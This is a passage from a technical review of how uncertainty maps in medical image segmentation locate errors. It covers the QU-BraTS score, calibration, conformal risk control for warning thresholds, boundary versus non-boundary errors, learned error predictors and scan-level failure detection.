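With 800 true positives, 200 false positives and 100 false negatives, deletion must remove more than 1.4 false voxels for every true one. Jungo and Reyes's ensemble met this condition in only 32% of brain-tumour patients and 31% of skin images, even at its best threshold. They found that deletion worked best for networks that mark too much. The vessel network marks too much. On scans like its training data, it found 92% of the vessel voxels, but only 75% of the voxels it marked were vessel.

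### The QU-BraTS score

BraTS is a competition in brain-tumour segmentation. Its organisers wanted a score that improves when a map flags errors and falls when it flags correct voxels. In 2020, 14 teams submitted outlines for 166 patients with an uncertainty between 0 and 100 at every voxel. At each of a series of thresholds, the organisers removed the voxels at or above it and recorded

- the Dice score of the remaining voxels,
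- the share of true positives removed, and
- the share of true negatives removed.

They plotted each quantity against the threshold, took the areas under the three curves ($A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$ in the same order), and combined them:

$$\mathrm{score}=\frac{A_1+(1-A_2)+(1-A_3)}{3}.$$

Mehta and colleagues illustrate the score with two image slices. At a threshold of 25, Dice has risen from 0.94 to 0.97 in the first slice and from 0.92 to 0.975 in the second. The second slice now has a slightly higher Dice, but it has lost 25% of its true positives, compared with 10% for the first. Linear interpolation between the four thresholds they list gives a score of about 0.975 for the first slice and 0.954 for the second.

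Background still distorts this score. In the second slice, a threshold of 25 removes 0.96% of the true negatives, which hardly affects the score. But if tumour filled only 0.1% of a scan, flagging 0.96% of the background would give the reviewer an area almost ten times the size of the tumour to check.

One team found that it scored better by marking every voxel it had labelled as tumour as certain and allowing uncertainty only in the background. Because there are few tumour voxels, flagging some correct ones lowers the score far more than flagging the same number in the background. A clinician using that map would get no warning where background had been wrongly labelled as tumour.

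### Good calibration can coexist with a useless map

A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the labels it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The expected calibration error measures the departure from this ideal. Researchers sort the $N$ voxels into bins by confidence, and average the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of voxels $n_k$ in each bin:

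$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{accuracy}_k-\mathrm{confidence}_k\bigr| .$$

In the scan with 1% errors, a network that reported 99% confidence at every voxel would have a calibration error of zero, but its uncertainty map would be a uniform grey. A network that reported 100% confidence everywhere would have a calibration error of only 1%, and its map would be blank.

Jungo and Reyes found in 2019 that a method with lower calibration error can be worse at locating errors. On brain tumours, a network with a second output that estimated the noise in the data had a calibration error of 1.13%, compared with 1.76% for a network trained with heavy dropout. But its uncertainty-error overlap was 0.05, against 0.41 for the dropout network, so it gave almost no indication of where the errors were. The comparison is slightly uneven because they had to convert the noise estimates into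 confidences before calculating the calibration error.

They also showed that calibration over a whole dataset can hide problems in individual patients. The methods were well calibrated across all voxels of all patients, but they were underconfident in about 28% of the brain-tumour cases and overconfident in about 32%, and these deviations cancelled out in the total. Large backgrounds lowered the calibration error further. The ensemble's error was 0.9% on brain scans and 7.1% on skin photographs, which contain less background.

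Later work supports the distinction between calibration and error detection. Mehta and colleagues point out that temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's raw scores by one number, can make two quite different models equally well calibrated. With two labels, scaling does not change the order of the voxels from most to least uncertain. It can therefore improve a single network's calibration without changing its AUROC or which voxels would be flagged first.

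Jungo and Reyes's other main finding, that the methods performed about equally, is less settled. According to Mehta and colleagues, a 2020 comparison by Jungo and others found deep ensembles more reliable than the alternatives. Mehta and colleagues' own test of six methods on 50 patients had no clear winner. The method with the best Dice curve also removed the most correct voxels.

### Choosing the warning threshold by conformal risk control

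These scores are used to compare maps, but a clinic also has to pick a threshold. Conformal risk control sets it based on the share of errors the clinic is willing to miss. Paul and colleagues apply this method to warnings.

1. Set a target $\alpha$, such as missing at most 20% of a scan's wrong voxels on average.
2. Collect $n$ calibration scans that have reference outlines and played no part in training. Only scans with at least one error count.
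3. For each candidate threshold $t$, calculate the share of each scan's errors that would go unflagged. This is the scan's loss $L_i(t)$, between 0 and 1.
4. Choose the threshold with the smallest area to review among those that satisfy

$$\frac{L_1(t)+\dots+L_n(t)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha .$$

Here is an invented example with 19 calibration scans and a target of 20%.

| Warning threshold | Sum of losses | Average loss | (Sum + 1)/20 | Within target? |
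|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 4.2 | 22% | 26% | No |
| 0.20 | 3.4 | 18% | 22% | No |
| 0.10 | 2.6 | 14% | 18% | Yes |

The rule selects 0.10, although the average loss at 0.20 was already below the target. The extra 1 is the largest possible loss on the next patient's scan, whose actual loss is unknown. If the new scan comes from the same source as the calibration scans, it is equally likely to be any one of the $n+1$. Its expected loss is then no more than the average over all of them, and the rule keeps that average within the target even if the new scan's loss is 1. Even with no missed errors, the left side is still $1/(n+1)$, so a 20% target needs at least 4 calibration scans and a 5% target at least 19.

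The argument holds only if flagging more voxels never increases the loss. This is true of the share of missed errors, but other quantities a clinic might care about, such as the share of false warnings, can rise or fall as the threshold moves. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to such cases, with bounds that depend on how much the chosen threshold changes when one calibration case is left out.

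With a 20% target, Paul and colleagues' warnings missed an average of 18% of the errors in both the skin and the ultrasound test images. They covered 9.8% of the average skin image and 15.1% of the average ultrasound image, and nearly three quarters of the flagged area was correct. (These warnings came from the error-predicting network. The same rule works for a disagreement map, but a map that ranks errors less well needs a larger area to meet the target.)

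Flagging more of an image catches more errors, but most of the added area can be correct. When Paul and colleagues flagged the riskiest 10% of each ultrasound image, they missed 24% of the errors on average. Flagging 20% reduced this to 14%, but 93% of the additional area was correct. They chose the 20% target for research purposes, and no clinical study has established what share of missed errors is acceptable.

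### An average over patients from the same source

The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets as well as over patients. Paul and colleagues tested this by re-splitting their calibration and test images 500 times, with a separate threshold for errors far from the predicted outline. In the skin images, the share of these errors that was missed averaged 19.4%, just under the 20% target. But it exceeded the target in 41% of the splits, so a clinic that calibrates once could easily exceed it too.

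Individual scans vary much more. Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer (2026), in *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation*, used the same rule to enlarge outlines instead of drawing warnings. For each organ, they lowered the probability threshold for including a voxel until the network missed no more than 10% of the organ on average. With 25 calibration scans, the average miss rate stayed at or below 6.6% for every organ with a usable threshold. Yet for one organ, 17.4% of scans exceeded the 10% limit, and in the worst scans the outline missed almost the whole gallbladder or right kidney. Luo and Zhou (2025), in *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation*, also describe very high miss rates in some images and negligible ones in others.

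Stricter methods limit how often individual scans exceed the tolerance. *Conformal Lesion Segmentation for 3D Medical Images* (2025) presents a method that, with a chosen probability, keeps the share of lesion voxels missed in a new scan below a set level. Such limits can require warnings over a large part of the image. When Paul and colleagues aimed to keep violations to 5% of cases, the warnings covered 23.7% of the average skin image and 38.6% of the average ultrasound image.

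No version of the guarantee necessarily holds at another hospital, because its scans come from a different source than the calibration scans. Adhikary and colleagues calibrated thresholds for 12 organs on a public research dataset, using a rule stricter than conformal risk control, and applied them to 163 scans from a different clinical collection. The average missed share exceeded the 10% target for seven organs. For the duodenum, it rose from 6% to 30%. Two of the five organs that met the target were the adrenal glands, whose threshold of zero labels every voxel in the scan as adrenal gland, so none of the gland can be missed.

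The clinic couldn't detect such a failure without outlining some of its own scans. In *Silent Failure of Conformal Risk Certificates Under Imaging-Site Shift* (2026), a threshold calibrated at one site to miss at most 15% of vessel pixels in retinal photographs missed 27% at another. The paper also proves that recalibrating the probabilities doesn't help if it preserves their order, because the rule then selects the same pixels.

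New calibration scans from the site can restore the guarantee. Six labelled images were enough for the retinal vessels. In the CT study, 25 local scans gave useful thresholds for six organs, including the liver and kidneys. For the other six, the outlines met the target only because they enclosed so much tissue that less than 0.2% of it belonged to the organ.

### Missed voxels and missed lesions

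Paul and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zheng and Ray of tumours on combined PET and CT scans, which found that a single threshold for the whole image could guarantee a limit on missed tumour voxels but not on missed lesions. A small tumour overlooked beside a large one adds little to the share of tumour voxels missed. Lowering the threshold adds voxels to which the network gave at least some probability of being tumour, but it can't recover a lesion that the network treated as background.

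Vargas, Rossi and Zuluaga, in *Beyond Morphological Dilation*, examined one network's outlines of 1,239 brain tumours. In 46% of patients, the network missed at least one separate piece of the enhancing tumour, the part that lights up after an injection of contrast agent. The missed pieces made up less than 2% of that tumour's volume in about 95% of patients, so they would barely count towards a target for missed voxels. Outlines drawn with a probability threshold could contain the entire tumour in 90% of patients only by including nearly the whole image.

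## How well does disagreement find errors away from object boundaries?

Disagreement tends to be highest along the outlines a network has drawn, but missed pieces of tumour often lie where it has drawn nothing. In heart ultrasound, *VIDS-Seg* (2026) describes an ensemble whose uncertainty was concentrated at the edge of the left ventricle and did not cover many of the error-prone regions in infants, who differed from the patients in the training data. Most wrong voxels lie near an outline, so a disagreement map can score well by highlighting edges. However, a reviewer who follows the outline will check those areas anyway, and may never look at a missed lesion elsewhere.

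### Why the maps trace the outline

A voxel at the edge of an organ usually contains both the organ and its surroundings, and the resulting mixed signal is called the partial volume effect. On CT, a voxel that is half muscle (50 HU) and half fat (about -100 HU) measures about -25 HU. That value matches neither tissue, so you can't tell from the scan which label is right.

Ensemble members also put the same edge in slightly different places. Suppose member $m$ puts it at position $s_m$, and its probability at position $x$ depends only on the distance from there, so that $p_m(x)=g(x-s_m)$. If the shifts are small and centred on zero,

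$$\mathrm{Var}(x)\approx g'(x)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(s).$$

The slope $g'$ is steep at the edge and almost flat elsewhere. For example, if the members' probabilities follow an S-shaped (logistic) curve that rises from 0.12 to 0.88 over 4 mm, and the curve's position varies between members with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm, then the standard deviation of their probabilities is about 0.12 at the edge, 0.02 at 3 mm from it and 0.001 at 6 mm. Members that differ only by this half-millimetre shift still produce a bright outline in a map of their disagreement.

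In a small structure, these shifts affect a large share of the voxels. For a spherical tumour with a 10 mm radius, the tissue within 1 mm of the surface, inside or outside, has 60% of the tumour's volume. If two members predict spheres that differ by 1 mm in radius, their Dice score with each other is only 0.86.

Entropy of the mean peaks where the mean probability crosses 0.5, which is also where the final outline runs, so correct and incorrect outlines both get a rim of high entropy. This may be why Xing, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-aware and uncertainty-guided deep learning for multimodal magnetic resonance imaging segmentation*, saw high entropy mainly around the edges of stroke lesions, although they used a single network. A false detection also gets a rim, often around a low-entropy centre, but a lesion that every member misses has no outline and therefore no rim.

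If blur in the image caused most of the brightness, the map would be brighter along blurred edges than along sharp ones. *Principle-Guided Supervision for Interpretable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) shows heart images in which the maps from several existing methods differed little between the two. These examples are weak evidence because they were used to illustrate a competing method, but they suggest that part of the bright rim would appear around any outline.

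### When a boundary error is a difference between experts

Suppose one expert draws the edge of a tumour 2 mm further out than another, and a network draws it midway between them. The network's outline is then 1 mm too far out all the way round according to one expert and 1 mm too far in according to the other, but perhaps neither would bother to correct it.

Maganti and Gowda (2026), in *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation*, examined retinal photographs in which two observers had marked the blood vessels. The observers disagreed on 5.3% of the pixels, and 91.7% of the disputed pixels lay within two pixels of a boundary. Many of these vessels are only a few pixels wide, so much of their area is close to a boundary anyway. On the disputed pixels, every uncertainty measure they tried was close to chance at detecting errors. This is unsurprising,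 because whether a label counts as wrong there depends on which observer's marking is used as the reference. Maganti and Gowda conclude that this ambiguity explains some, but not all, of the failures at boundaries and in thin vessels.

Annotators can disagree about what to outline as well as where its edge lies. Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh (2025), in *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?*, compared 5,111 outlines of 2,394 skin lesions by 15 annotators. The average Dice score between outlines of the same lesion was 0.79 for benign lesions and 0.75 for malignant ones. About a third of the images scored above 0.90, but in 23 images the outlines didn't overlap at all, so the annotators had evidently marked different things. Some annotators were novices, and some outlines were generated by software and accepted by a person, so skill and tools account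 for part of the spread.

An ensemble can learn these differences only if its training data contain them, but developers often merge several experts' outlines into one before training. Jungo, Meier and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effect of Inter-observer Variability for a Reliable Estimation of Uncertainty*, used simulated images with five artificial observers to test the effect of merging. They scored how strongly a network's uncertainty coincided with the observers' disagreement. The score was 0.68 when the network trained on all the outlines, 0.54 when it trained on the majority vote and 0.30 when it trained on the area common to all five. The network trained on all the outlines was no less accurate than the one trained on the majority vote. On 30 brain scans taken after tumour surgery and outlined by three radiation oncologists, training on all the outlines helped only in the half that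 the network segmented best.

Later methods train models directly on expert disagreement. *LEXU* (Abutalip, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) improved the pixel-level correlation between uncertainty and expert disagreement by 23%. The model in *Harmonized Feature Conditioning and Frequency-Prompt Personalization for Multi-Rater Medical Segmentation* (2026) had almost no uncertainty where the annotators agreed and the most where they disagreed. Matching expert disagreement is useful for showing ambiguity, but it is a different aim from finding errors. An uncertainty map that matched it perfectly would show no uncertainty over a lesion that every expert would mark but the network missed.

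### What a warning on 10% of the image finds

Paul and colleagues measured how many non-boundary errors each kind of map finds, counting any error more than 5 pixels inside or outside the predicted outline as non-boundary. They used 325 skin images and 98 breast ultrasound images, all 2D and resized to 256 × 256 pixels.

Non-boundary errors made up 21.6% of the wrong pixels in the skin images and 37.9% in the ultrasound images. At least one such error appeared in 40% of the skin images and 53% of the ultrasound images. In ultrasound, most came from false detections in dark areas and from lesions that the network missed entirely. When the network missed the only lesion, it drew no outline, so the whole image counted as non-boundary.

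To make the disagreement map, the researchers trained five networks, each without a different fifth of the training images, and took the variance of their outputs. A sixth network, trained on all the training images, drew the masks used to test how well every map found errors. For each map, the researchers flagged the 10% of each image with the highest scores. The table shows the share of non-boundary error pixels that were flagged, and the share of error patches (connected groups of at least 25 wrong pixels) that were at least one-tenth flagged.

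| Map | Non-boundary error pixels found, skin | Same, ultrasound | Error patches found, skin | Same, ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the sixth network | 21.4% | 15.2% | 51.2% | 38.4% |
| Entropy over eight altered copies of the image | 23.6% | 16.9% | 53.8% | 40.5% |
| Disagreement of the five networks | 26.8% | 20.4% | 56.1% | 43.1% |
| Error predictor that sees 5 × 5 pixels | 33.1% | 24.8% | 60.3% | 46.6% |
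| Network trained to predict the probability of the true label | 42.9% | 34.7% | 66.8% | 54.8% |
| Error predictor that sees the whole image | 51.2% | 43.7% | 73.1% | 62.2% |
| Same, with distance to the outline as an extra input | 52.6% | 42.9% | 74.8% | 61.5% |

Flagging 10% of each image at random would find about 10% of the non-boundary error pixels. Disagreement found two to three times as many and beat entropy on both datasets, but it missed nearly three quarters of them in skin and four fifths in ultrasound. It did better on patches, partly because a patch counted as found once a tenth of it was flagged. That may be a fair way to count, since a reviewer who sees a warning on one corner of a missed lesion can find the rest.

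The design probably understates how well six networks could find errors. If five networks all marked a lesion that the sixth missed, their variance there would be close to zero, but comparing their average with the sixth network's mask would expose the error. An ensemble that draws its own mask doesn't have this check, so its unanimous errors go unflagged.

### Networks trained to predict errors

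The best maps in the table came from a network trained to predict segmentation errors. A segmentation network's masks of its own training images would be poor training examples for this, because they are unrealistically good. Paul and colleagues therefore ran each of the five segmentation networks on the fifth of the images it had not seen, and compared the resulting masks with the reference outlines to find the wrong pixels. The error predictor learned to identify these pixels from the image, the segmentation probability, the mask and the distance to the predicted outline.

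Most of the gain came from using the whole image. Three variants of the 5 × 5 predictor, with extra inputs or more parameters, found at most 35% of the non-boundary error pixels in skin and 26% in ultrasound. A small window in the middle of a missed lesion may look like ordinary tissue, but the full image may show that the lesion has no mask. The distance input made little difference, and the ultrasound results were slightly better without it.

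The error predictor also runs faster than the five networks, at 3.5 milliseconds per image against 19.7. It still requires training an ensemble, though, since its training examples came from the same five networks. It works best with the kind of network it learned from. When the researchers paired it with a different segmentation network and reset the thresholds, it had to flag 12.6% of the average skin image to meet the same targets, compared with 10.3% for a predictor trained on that network's own errors.

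Other studies also favour learned predictors, with reservations. In Maganti and Gowda's tests, a learned predictor caught more errors than the plain uncertainty map in 16 of 18 comparisons, with each flagging 20% of the pixels. It helped most where the original map was weak. For one network on polyp images, Monte Carlo dropout caught 58% of errors and the learned predictor caught 87%. These figures include boundary errors, so they don't show how much of the gain came from errors away from boundaries.

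For 3D scans, *SegQC* (2024) reports a network that found 77% of the errors in outlines of the fetal body and 74% in outlines of the fetal brain. About half of what it flagged was a real error (48% and 55%). Training a network on errors doesn't by itself shift its warnings away from the boundary, because most of the errors it learns from are there. In *Enhancing Neuro-Oncology Through Self-Assessing Deep Learning Models* (2025), a brain-tumour network trained to map its own errors still produced maps that highlighted the tumour boundary.

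A learned error predictor also misses some confident errors. In one example from Paul and colleagues, the segmentation network marked a compact false lesion far from the real one, and the error predictor flagged the false lesion's rim but not its interior. In another, the network missed a small lesion entirely, and the error predictor responded only weakly. Paul and colleagues conclude that no threshold could catch such errors without flagging a large part of the image.

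Disagreement can also rise away from boundaries when something in the image is unfamiliar. Wojciechowska, Malacrino and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing liver fibrosis measurement*, trained an ensemble to mark collagen on stained liver slides and applied it to biopsies from more than 20 clinical sites, whose stains varied widely. The ensemble's uncertainty maps identified artefacts and areas unlike the training data. Artefacts that resemble the target are harder to flag. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) describes bright reflections in retinal photographs that a network confidently labelled as vessels. Neither Monte Carlo dropout nor predictions on flipped and rotated copies of the images caught these errors reliably.

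### One warning threshold or two

A warning threshold can meet its target for the whole image and still miss every error far from an object's boundary. Suppose an image has 900 wrong pixels near the boundary and 100 far from it. Warnings that cover all of the 900 and none of the 100 miss only 10% of the errors, which meets a target of missing at most 20%.

Paul and colleagues found this pattern when they applied conformal risk control with a 20% limit, using labelled scans to set the threshold. They then set separate thresholds for the boundary band and the rest of the image, each with its own 20% limit. Both versions used the error predictor, not ensemble disagreement.

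| | Skin, one threshold | Skin, two thresholds | Ultrasound, one threshold | Ultrasound, two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-boundary errors missed | 31.8% | 19.3% | 36.4% | 20.9% |
| Boundary errors missed | 13.7% | 18.8% | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| Average share of the image flagged | 9.8% | 11.4% | 15.1% | 20.0% |
| Share flagged at the 95th percentile of images | 19.6% | 23.5% | 27.2% | 38.5% |
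| Patches of missed lesion found | 72.2% | 81.8% | 61.1% | 76.3% |

With separate thresholds, a reviewer would have to check an extra 1.6% of the average skin image and 4.9% of the average ultrasound image. The segmentation was correct in most of this added area. The number of flagged regions per ultrasound image also rose, from about three to five. In one in twenty ultrasound images, the flagged regions covered at least 38.5% of the image.

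Flagging more pixels did not by itself produce the improvement. When the researchers flagged the same number of pixels in each image but chose those with the highest predicted risk, they still missed 28.4% of the non-boundary errors in skin images and 26.2% in ultrasound. Most of the extra pixels fell along the outline because the predicted risk was highest there.

No thresholds were set on the disagreement map, but results for two weaker maps give an idea of how much of the image it would have to flag. With the 5 × 5 error predictor, meeting both limits on skin images meant flagging 17.8% of the average image instead of 11.4%. With the entropy of a network trained to be uncertain where it errs, the figure was 16.9%. Disagreement found fewer non-boundary errors than the 5 × 5 predictor, so it would probably have to flag at least as much.

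The two thresholds failed on 200 skin images from an outside collection, missing 26.2% of the non-boundary errors and 21.4% of the boundary errors. The lesions in these images were larger, and the network's outlines tended to stop short of their margins. Resetting the thresholds on 100 of the new images brought both average miss rates back to about 19% and raised the flagged area from 13.9% to 16.2%. Even then, the non-boundary miss rate exceeded 20% in 41 of 100 random splits of the collection.

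These results all come from single 2D images, most of which show one lesion. In a 3D scan, a reviewer would have to follow scattered warnings through many slices, and a missed lesion could lie in a slice where the network outlined nothing. Paul and colleagues did not test 3D scans or measure whether reviewers corrected the flagged errors.

### Lymphatic structures on CT

Reitani's 2026 master's thesis, *Calibration and Uncertainty Visualisation in Medical Image Segmentation*, provides evidence from 3D scans. He used 45 full-body CT scans with outlines of the lymphatic system, which filled less than 1% of each scan. He trained cross-validation ensembles of five networks and repeated the experiment with four different sets of five test scans. For each uncertainty measure, he chose the warning threshold that gave the best overlap between flagged voxels and errors.

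He evaluated the maps on voxels within 15 mm of the predicted or reference boundary, then again without the voxels within 2 mm of the predicted boundary. In the table, recall is the share of errors flagged, and the F1 score is the overlap measure he used to choose the thresholds.

| Ensemble measure | Recall within 15 mm | Recall without the 2 mm band | F1 within 15 mm | F1 without the band | Correct voxels flagged without the band |
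|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the mean | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 4.7% |
| Variance | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 7.3% |
| Mutual information | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 6.8% |
| Entropy minus its expected value at that distance | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 10.1% |
| Entropy above its 90th percentile at that distance | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 8.6% |

Excluding the band reduced entropy's recall by 37% and variance's by 22%. This fits the reasoning above, since entropy has to peak where the mean crosses 0.5 and variance doesn't have to. Recall fell by 41% for a measure that counts only voxels where some members favour lymphatic tissue and others favour background, and by 40% for a single network's entropy.

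The advantage of disagreement over entropy may not hold for other structures or when the edge is included. On heart CT, *GRC-ProbNet* (2026) found that disagreement between networks with different random initializations was concentrated at the edges of thin structures and matched the errors less closely than entropy did.

The last two rows of the table correct for the boundary effect. Reitani measured how high entropy usually is at each distance $d$ from the predicted boundary, in 1 mm steps and separately for the inside and the outside. His first correction subtracts this expected value:

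$$\mathrm{DEU}=H-\mathbb{E}[H\mid d].$$

Suppose a voxel 1 mm from the edge has an entropy of 0.7, where 0.6 is normal, and a voxel 8 mm from the edge has an entropy of 0.3, where 0.02 is normal. Plain entropy ranks the voxel near the edge higher. Subtracting the normal value at each distance leaves 0.10 and 0.28, so the distant voxel then ranks higher.

The other correction ignores any entropy below the 90th percentile for that distance, and rises to 1 at the 99th:

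$$\mathrm{EBCU}=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{H-q_{90}(d)}{q_{99}(d)-q_{90}(d)+\epsilon}\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If those percentiles are 0.1 and 0.5 at 8 mm, the distant voxel scores 0.5.

Subtracting the expected value raised recall outside the band from 0.39 to 0.56. Some of that gain came from flagging more voxels, because the share of correct voxels flagged also rose, from 4.7% to 10.1%. The F1 score was lower than for plain entropy or variance. A fair comparison would flag the same number of voxels in every map, as Paul and colleagues did. Recall varied between scans (standard deviations of 0.10 to 0.13) by about as much as it differed between the better measures.

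Most of this recovery didn't require an ensemble. The same subtraction gave a recall outside the band of 0.55 with one network and 0.56 with five. Both versions start from entropy, so neither can flag an error where every network is confidently wrong.

The percentile version flagged few boundary errors, so its recall rose when these were excluded, but only to 38%. Reitani suggests that clinicians may prefer such sparse maps because they are less cluttered, but he did not test this.

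The 2 mm band is also narrow for these scans. In most of them, pixels are 1.2 mm wide and slices are 5 mm apart, so the band covers one or two pixels within a slice and doesn't reach the next slice. If the network ends a lymph node one slice too early, the missing slice can count as a non-boundary error, even though it is an ordinary boundary mistake. Recall for whole missed nodes could therefore be lower than these figures.

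### When boundary warnings are useful

Some researchers regard uncertainty at the edge as a sign of a good map. Zeevi, Lieffrig and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially-Aware Evaluation of Segmentation Uncertainty*, argue that boundaries matter for treatment and surgical planning, and that standard scores fail to separate a map that follows them from one with scattered noise. One of the scores they propose compares the average uncertainty near the predicted boundary, $\mu_R$, with the average elsewhere, $\mu_{\bar R}$:

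$$\mathrm{BUC}=\frac{\mu_R}{\mu_R+\mu_{\bar R}}.$$

On prostate MRI, the map that the researchers considered better scored higher on this measure in 92% of cases, and on AUROC in 73%. The comparison is partly circular, because they had produced that map with a method that emphasises boundaries. The formula also has no term for segmentation errors, so a map that painted a band around every outline and left the rest black would score a perfect 1, even if the network had missed half the lesions.

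AUROC can also give a high score to a map that only marks object boundaries. Suppose the boundary band holds 10% of the pixels and 20% of them are wrong, while only 0.5% are wrong elsewhere. A map that flags the whole band and nothing else has an AUROC of 0.87, although it doesn't show which parts of the boundary are wrong. Maganti and Gowda found that AUROC was lower inside the boundary band than over the whole image, so some of the usual score comes from distinguishing boundary pixels from the rest.

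Boundary warnings are most useful where a small error in the outline has a large effect. Radiotherapy dose falls steeply beside a target. If it falls by 3 Gy per millimetre there, an outline that is 2 mm off misjudges the dose at the organ's edge by 6 Gy. On the far side of the organ, where the dose might change by 0.1 Gy per millimetre, the same error changes the estimate by only 0.2 Gy. In the study by Tozuka and colleagues, the rectum outline that hid a breached dose limit was wrong right beside the high-dose region. A clinic could therefore prioritise the parts of the boundary where disagreement is high and the dose gradient is steep, and skip other boundary areas with high disagreement. Neither Paul and colleagues nor Reitani weighted their warnings in this way.

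Boundary warnings also take less effort to act on when software does the checking. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses uncertainty maps to steer automatic corrections to cell outlines, and the corrections concentrate around the edges of the nucleus and the cytoplasm. A false warning takes up no reviewer time in this setup, but it can lead the software to spoil a correct edge, and the paper's example includes some newly introduced errors.

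## Can disagreement pick out whole scans that failed?

Reviewers need a single number for each scan that shows how far to trust its outline, so they can decide which scans to open and inspect with an uncertainty map. Large studies need one too, because a program may measure volumes from the outlines of thousands of brain scans without a person seeing them. In *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024) argue that the whole scan is often the most practical level for detecting failures, because an error in any part of the outline forces a decision about whether to keep it.

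Early studies paid more attention to voxels than to whole scans. According to Zenk and colleagues, a 2020 study by Mehrtash and colleagues dealt mainly with the calibration of voxel probabilities. In *Analyzing the Quality and Challenges of Uncertainty Estimations for Brain Tumor Segmentation*, Jungo, Balsiger and Reyes (2020) found that voxel uncertainty did not reliably show where the errors were, but they could combine the voxel values to identify patients whose segmentation had failed.

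### From a map to one number

The usual summary is the mean uncertainty over the whole image. A variant averages uncertainty over only the voxels that the ensemble labelled as the structure, so that large areas of easy background don't lower the mean.

Two other summaries skip the map and compare the members' outlines directly. Volume variation is the standard deviation of the members' volumes divided by their mean, $\sigma_V/\mu_V$. The average pairwise Dice is the overlap between the outlines $A_i$ and $A_j$ of two members, averaged over all pairs:

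$$\frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Dice}(A_i,A_j).$$

Here a high value means agreement. (A synthetic CT has no outlines to compare, so checks of whole synthetic scans have to summarise the spread of intensities instead.)

In this invented example, three ensemble members outline a large tumour in scan A and a small one in scan B. Each scan has 1,000,000 voxels, and every member gives each voxel a tumour probability of 0 or 1.

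| | Scan A | Scan B |
|---|---|---|
| Voxels each member marks | 10,000 | 200 |
| Voxels any two members share | 9,600 | 100 |
| Voxels with a split vote | 1,200 | 300 |
| Mean variance over the image | 0.00027 | 0.00007 |
| Mean variance over the predicted tumour | 0.013 | 0.17 |
| Volume variation | 0 | 0 |
| Average pairwise Dice | 0.96 | 0.50 |

Mean disagreement over the image is four times as high for scan A as for scan B. But any two members share only half of the voxels they mark in scan B, so scan B is much worse by pairwise Dice, and a reviewer would surely agree. Volume variation is zero for both scans because all three members mark the same number of voxels, although not the same voxels.

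### Large structures and small ones

Size causes the conflict between the two rankings. Suppose two members draw spheres whose radii differ by 1 mm.

| Radius of the smaller sphere | Tissue in dispute | Dice between the spheres |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 0.4 cm³ | 0.73 |
| 30 mm | 11.7 cm³ | 0.95 |

The disputed shell grows roughly with the square of the radius $r$ and the structure with the cube, so the larger sphere adds about 30 times as much uncertainty to the image but has the higher Dice score. For a small difference $\delta$ in radius,

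$$1-\mathrm{Dice}\approx\frac{3\delta}{2r}.$$

The same formula applies when one sphere is the network's outline and the other is the expert's. If the network is always 1 mm off and the ensemble's members always differ by 1 mm, pairwise Dice will correlate with the true Dice score even though it doesn't indicate which outlines are unusually bad. A reviewer could rank the outlines equally well by volume, without an ensemble.

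Geißler, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Structure Size as Confounder in Uncertainty Based Segmentation Quality Prediction*, measured how much of the correlation is explained by structure size. They trained networks on 1,204 CT scans and tested them on whole-body MRI scans of 30 volunteers, in which technologists had outlined 28 types of structure, from adrenal glands to the liver. They calculated a partial correlation, which shows whether the more uncertain structures still have lower Dice scores after accounting for volume. The table gives the results for an ensemble of ten networks.

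| Summary | Correlation between agreement and volume | Correlation between disagreement and Dice error | Same, adjusted for volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean mutual information over the structure | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Average pairwise Dice | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Volume variation | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

All three summaries showed more agreement on larger structures. Pairwise Dice had the strongest correlation with the true error before the adjustment for size, but mutual information had a stronger one afterwards. With Monte Carlo dropout, and with predictions on altered copies of the image, pairwise Dice still had the strongest correlation after the adjustment. A partial correlation of 0.73 is still substantial, so disagreement carries information about the error beyond the effect of size.

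Much of the correlation between ensemble agreement and volume comes from comparing different organs. Within a single type of structure, the typical correlation was only 0.2 to 0.3. A clinic that outlines only livers therefore has less reason to worry about size than one that outlines lesions, whose volumes can vary greatly between patients. Geißler and colleagues also recommend checking results against the average distance between the two surfaces, which depended much less on volume than Dice did.

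### Voxels, lesions and patients in multiple sclerosis

Multiple sclerosis leaves scattered lesions in the brain's white matter, and their total volume varies widely. Molchanova and colleagues trained two kinds of five-member ensemble on 33 MRI scans and tested both kinds on 33 more from the same sources, 99 from hospitals in Ljubljana and Lausanne, and 162 from Basel.

For each predicted lesion, they compared the ensemble's outline $L$ with the matching lesion $L_m$ from each member. The measure was intersection over union (IoU), the number of voxels in both outlines divided by the number in either:

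$$\mathrm{uncertainty}(L)=1-\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{IoU}(L,L_m).$$

The patient-level value comes from applying the same formula to all of a patient's lesion voxels at once. It resembles pairwise Dice, but compares each ensemble member's outline with the combined outline instead of with the other members' outlines.

They then drew retention curves, correcting the most uncertain items first, and measured the area under each curve, with a maximum of 100. The table shows the better ensemble's results on the Ljubljana and Lausanne scans.

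| Items corrected | Quantity that improves | Random order | Order by disagreement | Perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxels (mutual information) | Dice | 80.0 | 97.3 | 99.9 |
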